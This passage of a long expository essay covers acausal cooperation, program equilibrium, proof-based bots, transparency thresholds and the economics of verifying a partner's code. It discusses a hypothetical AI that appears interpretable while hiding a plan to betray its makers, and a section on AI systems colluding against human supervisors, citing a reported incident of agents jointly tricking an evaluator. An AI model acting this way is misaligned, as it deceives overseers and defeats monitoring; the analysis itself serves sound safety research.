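This assumes that my link with agents who have other goals is as strong as my link with agents who share mine. If the link with agents who share my goals is s instead of d, the condition for very large M is d > s/3. In a large universe, the decision to cooperate therefore depends on the ratio of the two links and hardly at all on their absolute strength. If only agents with my goals think as I do, cooperating mostly means that we each give up 1.

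Oesterheld argues that an agent's goals are largely independent of how it makes decisions, so twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty philanthropists. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both take non-causal reasoning seriously, although they have quite different values. This makes it plausible that the decisions of agents with different goals are somewhat linked. But it is slim evidence for a ratio above one third, and nobody has measured that ratio even among humans.

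Another worry is that some distant agents may tend to do the opposite of what I do. Oesterheld shows that this can't be true of agents in general. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For a hundred agents, that minimum is only −0.0025. A particular agent's choices could still be negatively correlated with those of the others, and if the number of agents is infinite, sums like these may have no definite value. Oesterheld acknowledges that an infinite universe causes severe complications but expects most of his conclusions to still hold.

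The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on it, including studies of unequal partners and of whether human choices resemble those of AIs, but adds that the topic isn't currently a research priority for the centre.

### What distant agents might want

Even a strong link between agents is useless if they can't find out how to help one another. According to Oesterheld, a partner must care about the state of the world, including the places where other cooperators live, and not only about its own conduct or experiences. Others must be able to infer what it wants and have the power to provide it, and everyone must benefit from the trade. He imagines a species that is otherwise an ideal partner but cares only about its own members. We couldn't help them, because they couldn't survive under our laws of physics. Nor could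 we do much for a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems, since they would probably have proved ours already.

Inferring goals from a distance may be the weakest part of the scheme. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin the result. An agent that understood everything about human values except boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single excellent experience. If other species' values are equally fragile, our attempts to help them may be worthless.

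Oesterheld thinks this is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, a world of repetitive happiness is still much better than one full of misery. Second, the help doesn't have to suit one particular species. If the goals of evolved species lie close together, an attempt to help one of them that goes slightly wrong will probably please another. If their goals form small, isolated clusters, such an attempt helps nobody. We don't know which is the case, because we have no data on alien values.

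He also answers the objection that we can never be confident enough of any foreign value system to spend resources on it. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, and that many others on Earth seem no rarer. This is a fair response to someone who gives her own goals special weight because she is sure they are common. But there is still a practical difference between goals I understand from the inside and goals I have guessed at. If each side's help is worth only a third of what it would be with full knowledge, the trade in the running example fails even between perfect twins.

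Partly for this reason, Oesterheld recommends actions that don't require much knowledge of alien goals, such as encouraging ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and a plurality of values. He also recommends making sure that our descendants, who will be better informed, take up acausal cooperation themselves.

Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, has another way to avoid detailed guesses. He thinks it is inefficient to trade by looking for a particular partner and making what it wants, such as paperclips. He suggests asking instead what a whole society of distant civilisations would value or tolerate, because many of them would then have a reason to respond. Critch calls the resulting standards "acausal normalcy" and expects them to look rather ordinary.

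Critch's main candidate for a universal norm is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing the edge of a body, a home or a country without the consent of whoever is inside. He thinks "ask before you enter my home" is more likely to be a universal norm than "follow this season's fashions". On a cosmic scale, civilisations that followed the norm would not settle in one another's territory uninvited. Critch suggests that moral philosophers have been working out such norms all along without describing their work this way.

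Agents can easily guess a norm against intrusion, and most have something to protect. But a civilisation that expects no stronger visitors gains little from such a norm. Agents may also discover the norm without following it, and my following it benefits me only if distant agents are then more likely to follow it too. Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

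Drescher, Oesterheld and Critch also disagree about what connects the agents. Drescher says it is ideal rationality, while Oesterheld says it is similarity, which can be quite weak. Critch requires only that the agents be able to follow the same argument about what to do, and here too he prefers self-referential arguments to chains of simulations. Defenders of simulation can reply that it links agents who are not alike, whereas similarity restricts me to partners who already think as I do. Proofs can also link unlike agents, but both methods need a description of the other agent, and nobody has one when that agent's existence is itself a guess. A civilisation could at best simulate, or reason about, a sample of the agents that might exist.

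### Settling the terms without talking

If Ada and Ben both decide to trade, they still have to settle how much each does for the other. Suppose Ada cooperates to a degree x and Ben to a degree y, each between 0 and 1, so that Ada gets 3y − x and Ben gets 3x − y. Both gain if each does more than a third as much as the other. If both cooperate fully, each gets 2. If Ada cooperates fully and Ben does half as much, Ada gets 0.5 and Ben gets 2.5. Both arrangements are better for each of them than no trade, and either can be stable if each would withdraw on predicting that the other will do less than its part.

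In a symmetric case the equal split is the natural choice. Economists call such a choice a focal point, following Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that people can often coordinate without talking by picking whatever stands out. Oesterheld adapts one of Hofstadter's puzzles to show how much this can help. Twenty people each receive a letter, and if exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If the twenty are identical, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. Numbering the letters from 1 to 20 lets the holders of 1 to 5 reply while the others stay silent, which succeeds every time if everyone finds that choice obvious.

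Many focal points on Earth are conventions, which distant agents don't share. Oesterheld compares them to two people from unconnected societies who meet in a narrow alley and can't know which side to pass on. Many distant trades don't require this kind of coordination. What Ada makes for Ben is worth the same to him whatever anyone else does.

Unequal partners need a rule for dividing the gains. Suppose my help is still worth 3 to you, but yours is now worth 9 to me. If we both cooperate fully, I get 8 and you get 2. Full cooperation also maximises the product of our gains, so it is John Nash's bargaining solution. Under a rule of equal gains, I would do everything I can and you would do only 40% of what you can, so that we get 2.6 each. Both rules are reasonable, and neither of us can ask which one the other is using.

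Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, with weights that give each of them the same expected gain. He rejects the simpler method of scoring everyone's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and adding up the scores. Under that method, a millionaire would have to devote half her wealth to a beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would do better to stay out. Equal gains give everybody a reason to take part, but they require a way to compare gains between agents with nothing in common, and Oesterheld doesn't claim to have found the right one.

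The terms also depend on when the agents settle them. In another of his examples, two players will each control a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. One player likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. Each can keep a given amount of cake or send the other player 20% more. Before they know the flavour, both would agree to send all the cake to whoever likes it more, because this gives each an expected value of 2.2 instead of 1.5. If the machines turn out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would like to renegotiate, so the deal works only if both commit to it in advance.

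### Commitment races and threats

Committing early can also let an agent take more than its share. Suppose I commit to doing only half as much as you do, and to doing nothing if you refuse. If you predict this, you do better to accept, because you then get 0.5 instead of 0, while I get 2.5. But you could have made the same demand of me, and if we both did, neither of us would give way and we would both get 0.

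| | You ask for an equal split | You demand the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| **I ask for an equal split** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **I demand the larger share** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each of us therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, which creates a commitment race. Between agents with no contact, coming first means being the one the other adapts to, not committing at an earlier time. If I work out your policy before choosing mine, I have to adapt to it. Good prediction, which was an advantage everywhere else, becomes a handicap. An agent may be tempted to commit before it has thought about its partner at all, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something disastrous.

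One remedy is to refuse every unfair demand, so that an agent that predicts the refusal gains nothing by making one. However, two agents with different ideas of fairness may each see the other's offer as unfair, refuse it, and lose the whole trade over a small difference.

A gentler policy is to accept unfair demands sometimes, but too rarely for you to gain by making them. In the example, a successful demand brings you 2.5 and an equal split brings you 2, so I should accept the demand less than 80% of the time. If I accept it 79% of the time, making it brings you slightly less than 2 on average. If you aren't trying to exploit me and only have a different idea of what is fair, we still trade most of the time. This works only on agents that take my policy into account before they fix their own, and an agent that has already committed blindly will keep making its demand.

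Unlike someone driving a hard bargain, someone who makes a threat would lose by carrying it out. Suppose I threaten to destroy something worth 3 to you unless you give me 1, and I would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat. If you give in with probability r, I expect to gain from making the threat only when r − 0.5(1 − r) is positive, so r must exceed 1/3. You can avoid such threats by being known to refuse them more than two-thirds of the time.

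Functional decision theory recommends refusing Schwarz's blackmailer for the same reason. Soares considers whether the blackmailer could get around this by threatening so stubbornly that refusal has no effect. To influence an agent that follows the theory, the blackmailer would have to be ready to carry out the threat while knowing that it achieved nothing. Anyone who makes the threat because it might work does not meet this condition. Soares thinks even a blackmailer who met it would probably fail, because giving in to genuinely stubborn agents would encourage others to make themselves stubborn and hide that they had done so on purpose.

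Whether an agent should refuse to give in to threats depends on what most threateners are like. Refusing keeps them away if most of them calculate whether a threat will work, but if most are spiteful by nature, it deters nobody and the agent suffers the damage every time. Critch thinks that people have focused far too much on such worst cases, and that doing so doesn't help them find good trades.

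### What an agent owes to those who can't predict it

Soares argues that it is a serious misunderstanding to think agents who reason in these ways are generous. A follower of functional decision theory cooperates only when the other player's behaviour depends on hers, and then only because she gets more of what she wants. She does not cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares also imagines a variant of Newcomb's problem in which somebody puts the million in the box whatever the player is going to do, and there she takes both boxes.

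He applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips. Its makers are deciding whether to release it, hoping it will then share the universe with them. Suppose they examine its design, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will share at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe may seem better to them than their alternatives, so they release it. But with the same limited understanding, they would also have released an AI that was going to keep everything. Their choice doesn't depend on what the AI will later do, so the AI has no reason to share.

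A weak link between the AI's choice and its makers' decision to release it would not justify sharing half the universe. If the makers would release a traitor half the time, a traitor would get half the universe on average. An AI that shared half would get no more than that, even if sharing made its release certain.

Soares thinks an AI might not give humans even a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. One objection is that even a tiny link should earn humans a tiny share, and surely they are not so bad at telling a cooperative AI from a treacherous one that they would miss out on that much. Soares replies that humans may well be more likely to release good AIs than bad ones in general, but what matters to this AI is whether the decision to release it would have been different if it had been going to act differently. By the time it has to hand over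 the star system, it can study what its makers did, and may see that they were looking in entirely the wrong place. Soares thinks it could then become confident enough to keep the star system.

Others hope that distant civilisations would refuse to deal with an agent that exploits the helpless. Soares grants that this could work in principle. Suppose that a share v of an agent's potential partners cooperate only with those who would also cooperate with a rock, and the rest are rocks. With the payoffs from the running example, cooperating with everyone gets the agent 2 on average, and exploiting the rocks gets it 3(1 − v), so it should cooperate with the rocks if v is above 1/3. Soares doubts that the real universe is anything like this. The principled partners would have to offer the AI enough to make up for losing half of everything it could reach, and if they wanted to support flourishing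 civilisations, they could do so with fewer resources in places where no such AI had taken over.

Oesterheld's ladder suggests another reply, that an AI that can't be sure it is the strongest agent in existence might spare the weak so that the strong will probably spare it. But Oesterheld also allows cooperators to exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate for the same reason. Humans who released an AI on a hunch might not qualify, and young children and animals certainly wouldn't. He regards this as a reason not to confuse such cooperation with morality, since most of us care about children and animals anyway.

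Soares sees some ways humans might survive. The AI could store scans of human brains in case it later meets aliens who will pay for them. Those humans would survive because of the aliens' compassion, and the AI would have made an ordinary sale. Some people also hope that training will make an AI kind. Soares thinks making an AI kind is about as hard as the rest of the problem of giving it good goals, and a kind AI would help without any bargain.

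The AI has an incentive to be easy to understand, because its makers might then release it, provided it really would share. It has a stronger incentive to look easy to understand while hiding a plan to betray them. To make the bargain safely, its makers would have to understand every part of its mind, rule out any hidden process that could later overturn its commitment, and check that it had understood what they wanted in return. Soares suspects that anyone who could do all this could build an AI that shared human goals from the start, and would not need to bargain with this one.

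## Compare prediction with reading the other's program

Ada and Ben each had to guess whether the other existed, what the other wanted and how the other would reason. If two people send computer programs to play for them, they can avoid most of this guesswork by letting each program read the other's code before it moves.

### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and returns a move, and the two moves determine the payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz relied on an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their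 disk space to public use. Both gain if both do so, but each would rather use the other's space and keep their own private.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz uses the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which later writers call CliqueBot. If the only other options are to always cooperate and to always defect, the running payoffs produce this game (your payoff comes first):

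| | Other: CliqueBot | Other: always cooperate | Other: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **You: always cooperate** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **You: always defect** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

CliqueBot never does worse here than either alternative, and it does better against another CliqueBot. A cleverer program wouldn't help, because the other CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, and no program can get more than 0 against a defector.

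A follower of CDT can accept this without taking a view on Newcomb's problem, because her choice of program causes the other player's move. She holds the other player's program fixed, but that program reads hers before it moves. If she replaces CliqueBot with a program that defects, the other CliqueBot reads the new text and defects too, so she gets 0 instead of 2.

This works only if the programs are final before anyone reads them and the text the other side reads is the program that runs. In Tennenholtz's set-up, a shared computer ensures both. Without one, I could show you CliqueBot and run a different program.

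CliqueBot compares programs' text and ignores their behaviour, so an extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. Cooper and colleagues imagine a second community that writes its own, slightly different version. Each version cooperates with its own copies, but the two versions defect against each other. If players chose independently among ten equally popular versions, they would cooperate one time in ten and get an average payoff of 0.2. Levine calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with programs that do exactly what it does. FairBot and the grounded simulator don't have this problem.

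Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, known as a folk theorem after similar results about repeated games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can limit it to, which is 0 in the running example. Under the theorem, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each gets at least its threat point. The players do this by all submitting the same text, which lists a part for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. Each program plays its part if all the programs match, but if one differs, the others punish the player who submitted it.

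As with recursive joint simulation, some arrangements are very lopsided. The shared text might have me always cooperate and you cooperate 40% of the time. I would get 0.2, you would get 2.6, and neither of us could gain by submitting a different program. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so access to each other's programs makes cooperation possible without making it likely. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists this as one of the main obstacles to using full transparency.

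### Surprises under full access

Even with the full text of a program, it can be hard to work out what the program will do. Critch and colleagues give the example of FairBot with its labels swapped, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates and loses 1 if each proof is limited to ten characters, because even this obvious proof is too long, but it finds the proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters.

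Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions from the way two copies of this program defect against each other. Two companies may get along because each gives the other the benefit of the doubt and neither understands the other very well. If they let each other see how they make decisions without changing that policy, each may be able to predict that the other will defect, and both predictions may come true. Before becoming transparent, each should switch to a policy like FairBot's and cooperate only once it is confident that the other will.

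Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, you will cooperate". Two such programs cooperate with each other and with FairBot once their limits are high enough, again because of Löb's theorem. This is surprising because each program's cooperation depends on the other's, which seems certain to produce a stand-off.

Critch and colleagues misjudged a program with the opposite aim, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They set its behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise and gave the answer as mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, it defects against everybody. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program will defect would also prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem,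 such a proof exists whatever the other player does.

Duclaux and colleagues also built a version of PrudentBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, which Critch and colleagues had posed as an open problem. The unlimited version cooperates with its own copies, but nobody knows whether the limited one does, because the answer depends on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

### Programs that receive a belief

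Agents can rarely show each other their exact programs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an AI model may answer questions without revealing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and that two agents may know little more about each other than that the same company made them. The researchers therefore study programs that receive a belief about the opponent instead of its program text. This belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

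A rule called a transparency map determines which belief your program receives for each program I might submit. If the belief always assigns 100% probability to my actual program, we are playing an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever I submit, your program gets no information about mine, and we are in effect playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

The programs also need a way to turn a belief into a move. For each program that its belief allows, the new version of FairBot looks for a proof that the program would cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution parameter. At α = 0.8, it must assign at least 80% probability to programs that it can prove would cooperate.

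This version of FairBot is no longer safe from exploitation. The real opponent may be one of the programs for which FairBot found no proof. Even if FairBot found a proof for the real opponent, that proof covers only what the opponent does when it can identify exactly which program it is facing, and the opponent may be as uncertain about this as FairBot is.

### Undetectable deviations

The central theorem of Duclaux and colleagues is about players who can change their behaviour without the opponent noticing. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, it could submit another program that makes that move and gives the opponent exactly the same belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) are exactly the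 pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

The proof is short. For the running game it goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which we both cooperate.
2. By assumption, I could submit a different program that defects here but gives you the same belief about me.
3. Your program then receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
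4. I get 3 instead of 2, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

The same argument works in any game, because in equilibrium each player's move must be a best reply to the other's. Every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium, since the players can submit programs that ignore their input.

Duclaux and colleagues prove the result for each player separately, so one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation in any pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only I have such deviations, I defect in every pure equilibrium. You then defect too, because cooperating would get you −1, while a program that always defects gets you at least 0.

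The theorem limits what prediction can achieve without information that tracks behaviour. You might know who trained me, when, and on what data, but if my owner can instruct me to defect without changing any of those facts, they give me no reason to cooperate. However, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a signal with only two possible values can sustain every outcome that full access can, as long as it reliably shows whether the other player has departed from the agreed policy.

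The signal can be imperfect. If your program cooperates whenever it receives a favourable signal about mine, the link strength d is how much more likely that signal is when I submit a program that cooperates than when I submit one that defects. As before, d has to exceed 1/3, and it is zero when my deviations are undetectable.

Testing a program on sample inputs has the same limitation. Duclaux and colleagues note that the program can still behave differently on any input you left out.

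But the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation between twins. It assumes that I can change my program while yours stays the same. This is right for a causal reasoner, and for two owners who write their instructions separately. Twins who follow EDT or FDT don't reason this way, and neither needs a signal about the other.

### An experiment with eight programs

To see what happens between no information and full access, Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment using the running payoffs and these eight programs:

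| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | if the other cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | if the other defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the other cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if the other defects against DefectBot but cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| FairBot with a limit ("DupocBot") | if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate |
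| FairBot with its labels swapped ("CupodBot") | unless it finds a proof that the other will defect |

When the players can read each other's programs in full, the game has three kinds of equilibrium. Everyone cooperates in the first and everyone defects in the second. In the third, the players randomise and both cooperate 11 times out of 18, for an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot at least one time in nine, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

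Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Exploiters can invade a population of only CooperateBots or only TitForTatBots, but no program in the set does better against a population of FairBots than FairBot itself.

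Next, they replaced full access with beliefs that put more weight on programs close to the opponent's real one. Behavioural signals base closeness on how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. Syntactic signals base it on how many edits it takes to turn one program's code into the other's, adjusted for length. For both, the transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

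At each level of caution, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a particular level of transparency and remained one at every higher level:

| Caution (α) | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, simulated populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle without settling. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ends there above the thresholds.

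The exact thresholds depend heavily on the design. At a caution of 1, a program has to be certain before it cooperates, but these signals leave some probability on every program in the set, including DefectBot, until they identify the opponent exactly. A cautious program might cooperate much sooner if a signal ruled out the defectors without identifying the opponent. Syntactic signals did surprisingly well, given that swapping two labels turns FairBot into a program that defects against its own copies. They may do worse with a different set of programs.

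The beliefs also contain more information than the programs use. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a program that had the transparency map could identify the other program exactly. The eight programs only check whether a total passes the caution level. The theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't apply here, because every change of program changes the belief. There is still no full cooperation below the thresholds, because a deviation has consequences only if the other program responds to the evidence of it.

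Duclaux and colleagues checked the full-access results with other sets of programs. When they added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. The troll that singles out FairBot caused the drop, because it cooperates even with DefectBot, giving DefectBot an advantage over FairBot. They ran the partial transparency experiment only with the original eight programs.

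The thresholds also depend on the same unsolved problem about the length of proofs. DBot cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot, as FairBot does. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot would have to prove, within its limit, that its own search for a proof about DefectBot will fail. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that FairBot can't do this, so it defects and gets 3. On the opposite assumption, populations with full access still reach full cooperation 95.9% of the time, and high transparency still leads to cooperation. But there is no longer a single threshold, because at the higher levels of caution full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and then disappears again.

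These programs are all fixed, whereas many AI agents learn. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with lists of adjustable numbers, and each player's behaviour depends on both lists. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own numbers to raise its own payoff. They find an exact strength of coupling at which this selfish learning switches from defection towards cooperation. In the running game, suppose a small adjustment to my numbers raises my probability of cooperating by s and yours by c. My expected payoff then changes by 3c − s, so I learn to cooperate when c is more than a third of s.

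### Cooperation as collusion

Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation in their experiment as a danger. Some methods of controlling AI systems rely on one system to check another's work or argue against it. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against their human supervisors. The paper cites reports of an incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others.

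A supervisor who wants to prevent collusion should therefore keep the agents' knowledge of one another below the threshold. Levine raises the same concern, and adds that humans may be unable to detect such collusion. It is hard to say how far the experiment supports this advice, because it used eight short programs, which are very different from large neural networks, as Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge. Withholding information also does not prevent collusion based on similarity, since two copies of one model might collude knowing only that they are copies.

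### The two methods compared

| | Prediction from general knowledge | Direct verification |
|---|---|---|
| **What an agent must know** | enough about how the other reasons for the link to exceed 1/3 | the other's program, and that this is the program that will run |
| **CDT** | cooperates only if it committed itself before the prediction | submits a cooperative program |
| **EDT** | cooperates while the other's move is unknown | submits a cooperative program, but may defect if it decides after reading |
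| **FDT** | cooperates if the prediction depends on its decision procedure | cooperates if the other's move depends on its decision procedure |
| **How the other can cheat** | by changing its behaviour without changing the evidence | by running a different program from the one it showed |
| **Without contact** | possible | impossible, unless the agent already has the program |

An agent that reads its partner's program can ignore the partner's upbringing, reputation and facial expressions, but it must be able to analyse the code. FairBot doesn't cooperate if the partner's code is too complicated for it to find a proof that the partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as a benefit because it rewards agents for being easy to understand. The method is poorly suited to large neural networks. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that if two networks read each other,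 at least one must take in a network with as many parameters as itself, while successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. Its experiments instead gave the networks a single similarity score. Networks that started from random settings learned to defect, while those first trained to cooperate with copies and exploit random opponents went on to cooperate part of the time.

Critch and colleagues also argue that verification is often possible where people assume it isn't. To reach a Nash equilibrium in a single game, each player needs some reason to believe the other will play its part, and players usually get this by communicating or observing each other. If they can learn that much, they could often show each other their programs or internal rules instead, and reach a better outcome. This is plausible for companies and software, but less so for two strangers whose only evidence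 about each other is general knowledge of human nature.

Verification works with more decision theories than prediction does, but mainly for whoever chooses the program. Inspecting an agent that will apply CDT afresh when its turn comes only confirms that it will defect. A follower of EDT also defects if she decides only after reading that the other's program will cooperate, just as she does after seeing her twin's move. Both can solve this problem by choosing a program before the reading starts.

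*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies a deeper difference. In a program equilibrium, the programs can read each other as they actually are, and each player considers changing its own program while the other's stays fixed. The paper's theory assumes that players are transparent to each other in every possible world, so if one player had chosen differently, the other would have known and might have had a different strategy from the start. Nobody has yet worked out how to adapt program equilibrium to this assumption.

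The two methods also fail in different ways. Someone relying on prediction may never find out that the signs were misleading, because a defector with the right background and manner looks just like a cooperator. With verification, a cheat has to get around the inspection, for example by substituting another program afterwards or recognising when it is in a simulation. That is usually harder, and a trusted computer can prevent some of it. But full access gives a hostile partner new opportunities. A troll can single out one program only if it can identify that program, and a player who reads the other's program before writing its own has the same handicap as the better predictor in a commitment race.

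Partners who will never have any contact can hardly ever verify each other's programs. The exception is an agent that knows its partner is an exact copy, since it can read the partner's program by reading its own. Any other agent has only a belief about its partner. Ben's belief about Ada comes from reasoning about agents in general, so it would stay the same if she rewrote her program. Both agents' deviations are therefore undetectable in the theorem's sense. If they are causal reasoners, neither helps the other in the only pure equilibrium.

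## Decide whether checking is worth its price

Reading or running a partner's program, even when possible, takes time and may require a programmer and a secure computer. The agent can check the program, trust the partner without checking, or decline the deal.

Take the trust game with the running payoffs, in which I may pay you and you may then reciprocate. Suppose I can pay c beforehand to find out what you would do. If I expect you to betray me with probability δ, then

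- trusting you unchecked is worth 2 − 3δ,
- checking, and trusting you only if you pass, is worth 2(1 − δ) − c, and
- walking away is worth 0.

A check saves me 1 whenever you would have betrayed me, so it beats blind trust when δ is greater than c. If c is 0.1, I should trust you when δ is below 10%, check when it is between 10% and 95%, and walk away when it is above 95%. If c is above 2/3, I should never check.

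So I need a prediction even to decide whether to check. But if you can work out how I decide, you may change your behaviour in response, which would change δ.

### Why nobody checks every time

In a 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues analyse a partner who responds in this way. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If Bobble cooperates, they make $50,000 and split it evenly. But Bobble can also instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice can't check the AI, she should refuse. Bobble therefore shares enough of the AI's code that she could pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and find out for certain what it will do.

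Alice can't check every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she would do better to save the $7,000 and trust it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would always steal. In the equilibrium that involves checking, both sides act at random, and each must therefore be indifferent between its two options:

1. Alice loses $100,000 if she trusts blindly and Bobble steals, so a check is worth exactly $7,000 to her when Bobble steals 7% of the time.
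2. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. Stealing gets it $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. The two are equal when she trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and checks 5/6 of the time.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

The price of a check determines how often Bobble steals, but not how often Alice checks. If the price falls to $1,000, Bobble steals only 1% of the time, but Alice still checks 5/6 of the time because Bobble's temptation is unchanged. Above $20,000, Bobble would have to steal more than 20% of the time to make checking worthwhile, and Alice would do better to walk away.

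With the running payoffs, you betray me with probability c and I check a third of the time:

| Price of a check (c) | You betray me | I check | My average payoff | Your average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 33% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 33% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 33% | 0.2 | 2 |
| above 2/3 | (I walk away) | never | 0 | 0 |

I check in 1/3 of the games, which is the deterrence threshold from the discussion of agents who may be under observation. My average loss is still three times the price of a check, because most of it comes from betrayal. You get 2 at any price below 2/3, so once the price is below that, you have no reason to lower it further.

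An easy check doesn't guarantee cooperation, because Alice walking away is also an equilibrium. If she is sure that Bobble will steal, she can't learn anything new by checking, and if she is going to leave anyway, Bobble has no reason to become honest.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, charging a player even a small amount to observe the other's move gives the same payoffs as hiding the move. If I am certain what you will do, I won't pay to look, and then you have no reason to do it. In the trust game, the checking equilibrium survives only because Bobble occasionally steals, which gives Alice a reason to check. Morgan and Vardy add that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

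### Games in which a check helps both players or harms both

Alice and Bobble both benefit from the option to check because their only problem is that Alice can't trust Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues generalise this to any game where both players would do better than in every existing equilibrium if the inspected player could visibly commit to a move first. Leaving aside some games with ties, they prove that the option to check then creates a new equilibrium that is better for both, as long as checking lowers the checking player's payoff by a small enough amount.

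The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition. If you visibly committed to cooperating, my best reply would be to defect, so I would defect whatever a check showed. A check helps here only if I have a settled policy of matching what I see, as the grounded simulator does. Kovařík and colleagues assume instead that anyone who checks then does whatever is best for themselves.

Their example of a harmful check is a start-up. One founder proposes the business, and if the other accepts, each earns 100. The second founder puts her share in an account with a four-letter password. If the first guessed it, his payoff would rise to 200 and hers would fall to −10. But with 456,976 possible passwords, he would almost certainly fail and go to jail, so he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. Now suppose he can simulate her choice of password for less than 100. He will do so and steal the money.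 She foresees this and turns down the business, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

The option to check can also harm the player who has it, and only that player, even if checking is free and voluntary. In one game, this player gets 2 when nobody can check. If she can check, the other player may choose a move to which her best reply is worth only 1, knowing that she will see the move and adapt. Players can also do best when the price of checking is moderate. If one player would exploit the other when checking is impossible, and would be exploited when it is free, then at either extreme one of them may be unwilling to take part.

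### Partners who randomise

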